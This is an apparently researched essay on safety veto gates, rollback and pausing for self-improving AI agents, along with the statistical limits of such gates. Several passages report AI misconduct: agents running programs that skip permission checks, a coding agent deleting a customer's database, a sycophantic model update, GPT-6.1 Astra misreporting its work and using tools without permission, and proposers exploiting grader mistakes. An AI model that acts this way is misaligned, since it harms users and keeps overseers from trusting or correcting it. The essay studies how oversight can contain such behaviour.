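A loop can also keep running an unsafe program when the rules haven't changed. The researchers took 42 programs that had already become unsafe and asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet to repair each one. The gate rejected the incumbent and both proposals in six cases with GPT-5.6 Sol and eight with Sonnet. In all 14 cases, keeping the incumbent left an unsafe program running, while going back to the founder restored safety.

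This result was almost certain in advance, because the incumbent had just failed and every founder was correct by design. The 198 longer runs that always kept the incumbent after a rejection are more informative, because they show how long a failure can last. In those runs, unsafe programs ran in 346 rounds after full testing began. In each of those rounds, the gate rejected all three versions, so the same code kept running. Qwen3 Coder was the editor in 345 of them. Better editors find repairs sooner, but the loop still needs a safe program to run until then.

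### Which version to edit next

The choice of which version to edit affects how quickly a loop recovers. Three less capable editors started from the same 42 unsafe programs and had six rounds to repair them. At the end, 14 programs were still unsafe when the editors worked from the current program, compared with one when they worked from the founder. With less detailed feedback about the failures, 20 and four were still unsafe, respectively. The gate and the rule for keeping the incumbent were the same whichever version was edited.

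Editing the founder is probably easier than editing the failed program, because the editor only has to avoid adding a bad shortcut rather than find and remove one. Most of the difference came from Qwen3 Coder. GPT-5.6 Sol repaired all 42 programs either way, and Sonnet left one unsafe when editing the failed program and none when editing the founder.

Unsafe programs still ran in some early rounds because the loop edited the founder without running it. When the loop ran the founder after each complete rejection and kept editing the current program, every version that ran was correct. An operator can therefore run one version while the proposer edits another.

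The best version to run may not be the best one to edit, even when every version is safe. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared four agents in each of four settings and had every agent produce three new versions by the same method. The highest-scoring agent did not produce the largest average improvement in any setting. This is partly to be expected, because the study measured improvement from each agent's own score, and a high scorer has less left to gain. The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) already considers both an agent's score and how few descendants it has when choosing what to edit.

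### Savings that survive full testing

Safe fallbacks would be less attractive if they prevented all useful optimisation. In the largest experiment, three editors worked on 288 starting programs for 12 rounds. The first two conditions in the table used half the test cases for the first three rounds and all of them after that, and kept the current program when every proposed edit was rejected.

| Condition | Unsafe at the end, of 288 | Fully correct at the end, of 288 | Running cost saved |
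|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the incumbent | 65 | 193 | 60.9% |
| Edit the founder | 10 | 269 | 47.9% |
| Validated rollback | 0 | 288 | 43.5% |
| Full testing from the start | 0 | 288 | 43.4% |

The 60.9% includes savings from programs that skipped necessary permission checks or left out permitted work. The two methods with no failures each still saved over 43% compared with the founder.

These figures exclude the cost of testing. If each version handles only one batch of work before the next round, testing costs more than the edits save. With 100 batches per version, average total cost over the 12 rounds, including testing, was 37% lower than the founder's under full testing and 35% lower under validated rollback.

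The study assumes that the tests are correct and the stated rules are complete. The researchers also tried self-editing agents on airline and retail conversations in which a customer withdrew consent before the agent acted. Agents sometimes proposed unauthorised changes afterwards, but self-editing did not make this more frequent. It is therefore well established that unsafe programs can stay in use among these permission programs, but how often this happens in ordinary agents is unknown.

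### When old test results expire

The last version that passed every test may be unsafe to restore after the rules change. Zhang and colleagues checked the latest version that had passed the complete old suite in each of their 72 runs. Under the new rules, 20 of these versions were unsafe, 15 made other errors and 37 were fully correct.

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) points out that an old result remains evidence about the system that was tested. It stops being evidence about the current system when something it depended on changes, such as the model, a tool or a permission rule. Such a change can come within a day of the test or not for a year, so a result's age alone doesn't show whether it still holds.

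Srivastava (2026) proposes in *R-BED* that each test result be stored with the exact configuration, an expiry date and a list of dependencies. A change would invalidate only the results that depend on what changed. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) likewise argues that a model update need not restart an evaluation. Reusing results could save many test runs, but only if the dependency lists are complete.

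*Change-Provenant Supervision* (Salas, 2026) shows why dependency records can't be relied on alone, since a list looks the same whether it is complete or someone forgot an entry. Salas made six changes to an invented policy, which invalidated 40 stored training answers, counting an answer once for each change that affected it. Complete records identified all 40, but after Salas deleted one important link for each change, they identified only 34. Checking every remaining answer against the current policy exposed the missed ones, and the system rejected all six faulty packages.

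Dependency records are a good way to choose which tests a veto gate should run first. But after a rule change, a version should pass all current safety tests before it goes into use.

### When the founder is not a safe fallback

The founder was correct in most of these experiments because the researchers designed it to be. A real founder may have faults that later edits repaired, and a rule change can make even a good founder unsafe. In 24 more histories, Zhang and colleagues added a requirement for receipts that every existing program failed, including the founder. The editors found a correct version after one round in 23 histories and after two rounds in the other. In that last history, the rule that kept the incumbent ran an unsafe program for the extra round, while the other rule paused.

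The founder may also no longer suit its environment. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot whose gripper has been replaced, so restoring its old software doesn't restore its old behaviour. Similarly, an old prompt may rely on a tool that no longer exists or a model the operator has replaced.

Going back a single version isn't always enough either. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o and restored an older version. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, blamed "the last couple of" updates, so the version just before the final one may have had the same fault. Validated rollback deals with this by testing earlier versions, including the founder, until one passes.

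### What a rollback does not undo

Restoring an earlier version changes what the agent will do next, but it doesn't reverse what the agent has already done. Lonkar (2026) acknowledges this limit of his proposed gate in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*. When a Replit coding agent deleted a customer's database in July 2025, saved checkpoints made it possible to reverse the mistake. But IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026) also quotes an executive at a firm that sells such recovery tools, who warns that bank transfers are much harder to undo.

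A careless rollback can do new harm. If an operator restores an agent's memory from before it paid a bill, the agent may pay the bill again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes this danger and a similar one, in which a restored agent regains a revoked permission. Records of payments and current permissions should therefore stay outside the part of the agent that the operator restores. The survey found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

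Undoing one old edit while keeping later ones is harder than restoring a complete version. In *EvoUndo*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to write self-edits together with instructions for undoing them. Of 478 edits that improved the agent, 197 had no working undo. Restoring saved copies of the affected settings worked better than the paper's own method of generating undo instructions. It succeeded in all 300 cases when other changes affected different parts of the harness, but in only 159 of 300 when they affected the same part.

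### When a pause does harm

Pausing is the only fallback that doesn't require a safe version of the agent, but people may depend on the agent. Suppose an agent reminds 1,000 patients to take their medicine and sends one of them the wrong dose. Pausing it would prevent that error but leave the other 999 without a reminder. If nobody can take over, the pause may do more harm than the fault. Zhang and colleagues counted a pause as preventing unauthorised actions but not as completing the work, and their tasks did not measure harm from delay.

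Stopping halfway through a task can also be dangerous. An agent moving records to a new database might stop after deleting the old copies and before writing the new ones. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, describes an orderly pause in which the agent makes no further changes, holds or cancels queued operations, saves its current state and waits for explicit permission to resume.

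An operator may not have to stop everything. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends measures ranging from slowing an agent down to shutting it off, and recommends that whoever controls its environment reverse its effects where necessary. The medicine agent could keep sending reminders without stating a dose. A program with outdated permissions could lose access to shared folders but keep working in the user's own folders.

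The right default also depends on what would be stopped. Pausing when in doubt is easier to justify for a training run than for a service that patients rely on. After a security incident in 2026, OpenAI paused some of its AI training and adopted a new rule. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), staff must pause a training run or evaluation if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a model's behaviour is false. Pausing training can still delay useful work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that many workloads stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI gave priority to moving its safety and alignment work, which suggests that the pause had held up some of that work too.

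## What a strict veto costs in lost improvement

A veto gate also rejects good edits, so the agent loses those improvements. Some good edits fail a safety test by chance. Others do make one behaviour slightly worse, but improve the agent so much elsewhere that many people would accept them.

### How false rejections grow with the number of tests

Suppose a harmless edit has a 95% chance of passing each safety test. If the results are independent, it passes all $K$ tests with probability $0.95^K$, which is about 60% for ten tests. For 50 tests, the probability is about 8%, so the gate rejects about 92% of harmless edits.

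The test results are not independent if the gate scores several behaviours from the same runs, because one bad conversation can count against the candidate on both privacy and permissions. The table shows the chance that a harmless edit passes every test, assuming normally distributed errors with the same correlation between every pair of tests.

| Number of tests | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 | Tests always agree |
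|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 75% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 66% | 95% |
| 50 | 8% | 53% | 95% |

When tests tend to fail together, a strict veto rejects fewer harmless edits because the chance failures are concentrated in fewer of them. But 50 tests that always agree provide no more information than one, so perfect correlation isn't a useful goal. Tests can also conflict. For example, an edit that makes an agent refuse more harmful requests often makes it answer fewer harmless ones. If each test failed 5% of harmless edits by chance and no two tests ever failed the same edit, a harmless edit would pass all of ten tests only 50% of the time and would never pass all of 20.

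Running each test more times can recover most of the harmless edits that a strict veto would otherwise reject. To accept 90% of harmless edits, a gate with ten independent tests needs each test to pass them about 99% of the time, and a gate with 50 needs 99.8%. Under the proof-of-safety rule, reaching the higher pass rate takes only about 30% more runs per test. The total number of runs is about 6.5 times as large, mostly because there are five times as many tests.

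### What strict gates have cost in experiments

*Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) describes a system that learns one owner's private exceptions to a shared rule and stores them as changes to a model's weights. A gate checks whether the evidence for an exception is strong enough. With settings that the researchers chose by judgement, the gate lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points compared with no gate. After they tuned it on development data, the loss fell to 0.1 points.

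The tuned gate still blocked many bad proposals. When 10% of the labels were wrong, 17.8% of its proposals were worse than the shared rule, compared with 28.0% without a gate. But its looser settings raised the rate of false proposals. In a check on fresh data, the rate was 4.3%, compared with 0.2% for the stricter gate. With 100 records, it rose to 6.2%, above the intended limit of 5%.

Elsewhere the evidence is mixed. Wang and colleagues' SAGE gate raised final scores, most of all on tasks where the greedy gate had broken the most items. Hu and Tang found no such benefit from stricter gates when tests were small. A strict gate seems worthwhile when many proposals do harm and there is enough data to recognise the good ones. Both studies measured task quality, though. The clearest loss from a safety requirement so far is the 35 points of task success lost under the ablation gate when safeguards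 used scarce steps.

### Unlimited improvement at limited risk

Over an endless run, a gate would ideally keep accepting improvements while its total risk stayed limited. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether any gate can do both. Let $\delta_n$ be the chance that the gate accepts the $n$-th edit if that edit is unsafe, and let $\text{TPR}_n$, the true positive rate, be the chance that it accepts the edit if it is safe. The two conditions are

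$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \delta_n < \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \text{TPR}_n = \infty.$$

If the sum of the $\delta_n$ is finite, the gate accepts a finite number of unsafe edits on average, even if every proposal is unsafe. If the sum of the $\text{TPR}_n$ is infinite, the gate never effectively shuts down. A gate that rejects everything meets the first condition, which limits risk, but not the second, which allows improvement.

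The impossibility result concerns classifier gates, which take some measurements of an edit and sort it into "safe" or "unsafe". It assumes that the two kinds overlap in what the gate measures, so any set of readings that safe edits sometimes produce is one that unsafe edits sometimes produce too. A classifier then can't accept any safe edits without risking some unsafe ones. Scrivens shows that

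$$\text{TPR}_n \le C\,\delta_n^{\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is below 1 and $C$ depends on $\beta$ and on how different safe and unsafe edits look to the gate.

If the risk falls like $1/n^p$ with $p$ above 1, its sum is finite. By the inequality, the chance of accepting a safe edit then falls at least as fast as $1/n^{p\beta}$. If the overlap is strong enough, we can choose $\beta$ close enough to 1 that $p\beta$ is also above 1. The sum of the $\text{TPR}_n$ is then finite, so the gate accepts only a limited number of improvements on average, however long it runs. The Statistical Gödel Machine's error budget falls like $1/n^2$, so the theorem covers this kind of schedule.

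The theorem has an exception, which Scrivens acknowledges. If the risk falls as slowly as $1/(n \ln^2 n)$, its sum is still finite but the argument fails, and the best possible classifier may meet both conditions.

The assumption of a fixed overlap matters more for a veto gate. Safe and unsafe edits overlap partly because test scores are noisy, and more runs reduce the noise. If the gate must still pass a harmless edit 99% of the time on each test, lowering the chance of a false acceptance from 5% to one in a million under the proof-of-safety rule takes only about 3.2 times as many runs. A gate that slowly increased its number of runs could therefore limit its total risk and keep accepting harmless edits. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes the overlap stays above a fixed level. But extra runs don't help with a harm that no test measures, because the overlap there never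 shrinks.

Scrivens tested the theorem in a companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), mainly on a network with 240 weights that steers a simulated robot around obstacles. None of the 18 classifier configurations met both conditions. One accepted 37% of unsafe changes and 42% of safe ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Another, which Scrivens retrained every 50 steps, rejected everything after step 42.

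Most of these classifiers judged a change from the network's weights, or from statistics about them, without watching the robot move. When Scrivens let three other gates run the full safety check, two of them accepted no unsafe changes and still accepted many safe ones. The experiments are good evidence that reading the weights is a poor substitute for testing, but they provide much less evidence about a gate that runs the agent on safety tests.

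### What the theorem implies for a finite run

No real loop runs forever, so the more useful result is a ceiling for a run of $N$ edits. Suppose the gate's reading of an edit follows a normal distribution, and the averages for safe and unsafe edits lie $\Delta$ standard deviations apart. If the risks $\delta_n$ may add up to at most $B$, the largest number of safe edits that a classifier can accept on average, when all $N$ proposals are safe, is

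$$U^*(N, B) = N\,\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(B/N) + \Delta\big),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is again the chance that a draw from a standard normal distribution is below $x$.

With $\Delta = 1$ and $B = 1$, the ceiling is about nine edits out of 100, 33 out of 10,000 and 87 out of a million. This limit is severe, but it depends heavily on $\Delta$. If the remaining uncertainty comes from noisy tests, $\Delta$ grows with the square root of the number of runs, so quadrupling the runs doubles $\Delta$. The table applies the formula to 200 safe edits with a total risk of 5%.

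| Separation $\Delta$ | Runs needed, relative to $\Delta = 1$ | Most safe edits accepted, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 14 |
| 3 | 9 | 63 |
| 4 | 16 | 140 |
| 5 | 25 | 187 |

For a loop of a few hundred edits, then, the theorem limits improvement but doesn't rule it out. Scrivens agrees that a classifier may be good enough for runs of up to about 100 edits with a generous risk budget. The theory assumes that edits vary continuously, as changes to weights do. It may not apply to edits drawn from a discrete set, such as changes to prompts, tools and code.

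*The Self-Improvement Problem* rules out a general gate that is right about every candidate, but makes an exception for finite runs. If the number of proposals is known and finite, and every test ends, checking every proposal makes the gate reliable about the test score. Even then, a series of accepted edits can raise that score while the agent's true quality falls.

### Checking that a change stays within a safe region

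Scrivens proposes to replace the classifier with a check on how far the weights have moved. Start from a version $\theta_0$ that has passed a full safety check with a margin $m$ to spare. For the robot, $m$ is the closest it came to any obstacle. Let $L$ be a limit on how much the behaviour can change for each unit of change in the weights. The gate accepts a new version $\theta$ if

$$\|\theta - \theta_0\| < r, \qquad r = \frac{m}{L}.$$

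Within this distance, the behaviour changes by less than $L \times r = m$, so the robot can't reach an obstacle in any of the checked situations. If $L$ is correct, the gate accepts no unsafe version and needs no new test runs. When the weights reach the edge of the region, the system reruns the full check and draws a new region around the new version.

In the largest trial, Scrivens fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, for 200 steps. The distance check accepted 158 of the steps, or 79%. The full safety check, which used ten adversarial prompts, accepted the other 42, so the trial detected no safety violation.

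Ten prompts are a weak test. With 50 prompts, the distance check accepted a similar share of steps, but the full check rejected 20 of the 49 versions it examined, and the finished model did not count as safe. It would have been safe if every step kept had been safe, so either the distance check let an unsafe step through or training continued from a rejected version. For a model of this size, Scrivens had to estimate $L$ from small experimental changes and multiply it by five for safety, so the guarantee holds only if that estimate was high enough.

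The distance check also prevents some improvements. In a trial with the smaller language model GPT-2, where "safe" meant that the model still predicted text well, 92 of 100 changes outside the region were also safe. In another trial, a simulated robot arm had to avoid obstacles. As its movements improved, it came closer to the obstacles, and the safe region shrank until the arm almost stopped improving.

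By Scrivens's count, such a gate would accept about 500,000 of a million edits, against the classifier's 87. But this count treats a tiny edit the same as a large one. On the robot, the distance check accepted about half of the proposals when the changes were 30 times smaller than those given to the classifiers, and none when they were the same size. There is also no obvious way to measure distance for edits to text, since removing "not" from a safety rule changes only one word but reverses its meaning. The method therefore looks most useful for fine-tuning in small steps, with frequent full checks on a good set of safety tests.

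### Small losses that come with large gains

Running the tests more times won't get an edit through the gate if it really does make a safety behaviour worse. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 risky deletions a month and deletes the wrong file in 2% of them. It also gives rude replies in 1% of its 5,000 monthly conversations. A self-edit cuts the wrong deletions to 0.5% but raises the rude replies to 3%. A gate that lets each failure rate rise by at most one percentage point rejects the edit. The rejection avoids 100 extra rude replies a month, but the agent also deletes 150 more wrong files a month than it would have with the edit.

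The objection is strong because a veto counts every new harm against an edit but ignores the current agent's existing failures. If the same people face both harms and would rather have rude replies than lost files, it is hard to see whom the veto protects.

A defender of the veto can answer that a person may still approve the edit, openly and as an exception. A gate that trades losses against gains at a fixed rate would instead apply that rate to every later edit, including trades that nobody imagined when setting it. And a proposer that tries hundreds of edits will find the ones whose gains come from luck or from a grader's mistakes. A person reviewing one trade can ask for more runs or for a version of the edit without the rudeness. Recording who approved each loss, why they approved it and how large it was also lets somebody notice when exceptions start to add up.

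Letting reviewers grant exceptions to the veto works only as well as the reviewers' judgment. OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o although expert testers were uneasy about it. A reviewer who faces ten exceptions a day may approve them out of habit, especially when each comes with an attractive gain. If reviewers keep approving the same trade, changing the tolerance once, in public, is better than making the same exception every week.

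The argument for automatic trade-offs depends on how often an edit combines a large safety gain with a small loss that nobody can separate from it. If such edits are rare, handling them as exceptions takes little effort. If every other edit is like this, the operator has probably designed the tests or set the tolerances badly.

### Ways to lower the cost

When harmless edits fail by chance, the remedy that needs the fewest extra runs is to repeat only the failed tests. Suppose each test uses the 5% level and passes a harmless edit 95% of the time. The operator could instead run each test at the 2.5% level and, if the candidate fails, repeat it once at the same level with new cases. An unacceptable edit still has at most a 5% chance of passing, because each attempt gives it at most a 2.5% chance. For a harmless edit, the repeats add about 9% to the number of runs.

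| Number of independent tests | Harmless edit passes, one attempt | Harmless edit passes, up to two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 92% |
| 50 | 8% | 65% |

The operator has to fix this rule in advance, because repeating a failed test at the 5% level until the edit passes would give an unacceptable edit another chance each time. Saving runs matters most for robots. Each trial takes robot time, resets and supervision, and causes wear, according to *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*.

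Not every harm needs the same protection either. *RubricWorld* (2026) describes a system that edits the scoring rules of a language-model grader. It tests an edit for new errors at several boundaries in those rules, and each boundary $b$ has its own tolerance $\epsilon_b$ and its own error level. If $U_b$ is the upper confidence bound on the rate of new errors, the system commits the edit only if

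$$U_b \le \epsilon_b \quad \text{for every certified boundary } b,$$

and only if the evidence also shows that the edit repairs enough of the errors it was meant to fix.

A veto gate could set its tolerances by severity in the same way. With a tolerance of two points on all ten tests, a gate needs about 37,500 runs per version. Keeping that tolerance for file deletion and privacy but allowing five points for the eight milder behaviours reduces the number to about 12,300. The gate could also use a 1% error level for the severe harms and 10% for the mild ones. Somebody outside the loop should choose these numbers, as in Yang's proposal, where the candidate can't change the thresholds or the tests.

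With the looser tolerances, small losses in the milder behaviours can add up over many edits. For the most severe harms, the tolerance may have to be so small that no practical number of runs could show whether the agent meets it. In that case, it makes more sense to block the action in software than to keep testing whether the agent refrains from it.

When an edit causes a real loss, repairing the edit can preserve most of its gain. In the deletion example, the proposer might keep the new file checks and rewrite the sentence that made the agent curt. But each repaired version is a new candidate and needs its own share of the error budget.

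Human review is expensive, so it is better to use more test runs to separate real losses from bad luck, and to ask people only about losses that are probably real and might be worth accepting. Reviewing only the edits that fail a single test is less reliable. With ten independent tests, that rule would send reviewers 79% of the harmless edits that the gate rejects. With 50 tests it would send them only 22%, because most harmless edits would then fail several. An edit with one real loss also usually fails a single test, so reviewers can't tell bad luck from real harm by looking at the scores.

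### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI faced a similar choice about a whole model, and decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but worse in two areas of safety. It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. It also pushed ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that could be unsafe.

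The decision resembled a veto, since better task performance did not make up for the losses. But people made the decision about a finished model, using their judgement as well as test results.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness". GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness and gave up less easily when a task became difficult. The same persistence may make a model carry on when it should ask. If so, it is hard to remove the unwanted behavior without losing the improvement, and a fix has to make the model better at judging when to stop.

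Because of the decision, people who would have used a more capable model in October went without it. Mint also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently called for slower development of the most advanced models and said they would slow their own progress, so users may face similar losses again. However, Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI plans to find out what caused the decline and keep refining the underlying model, which could contribute to later versions.
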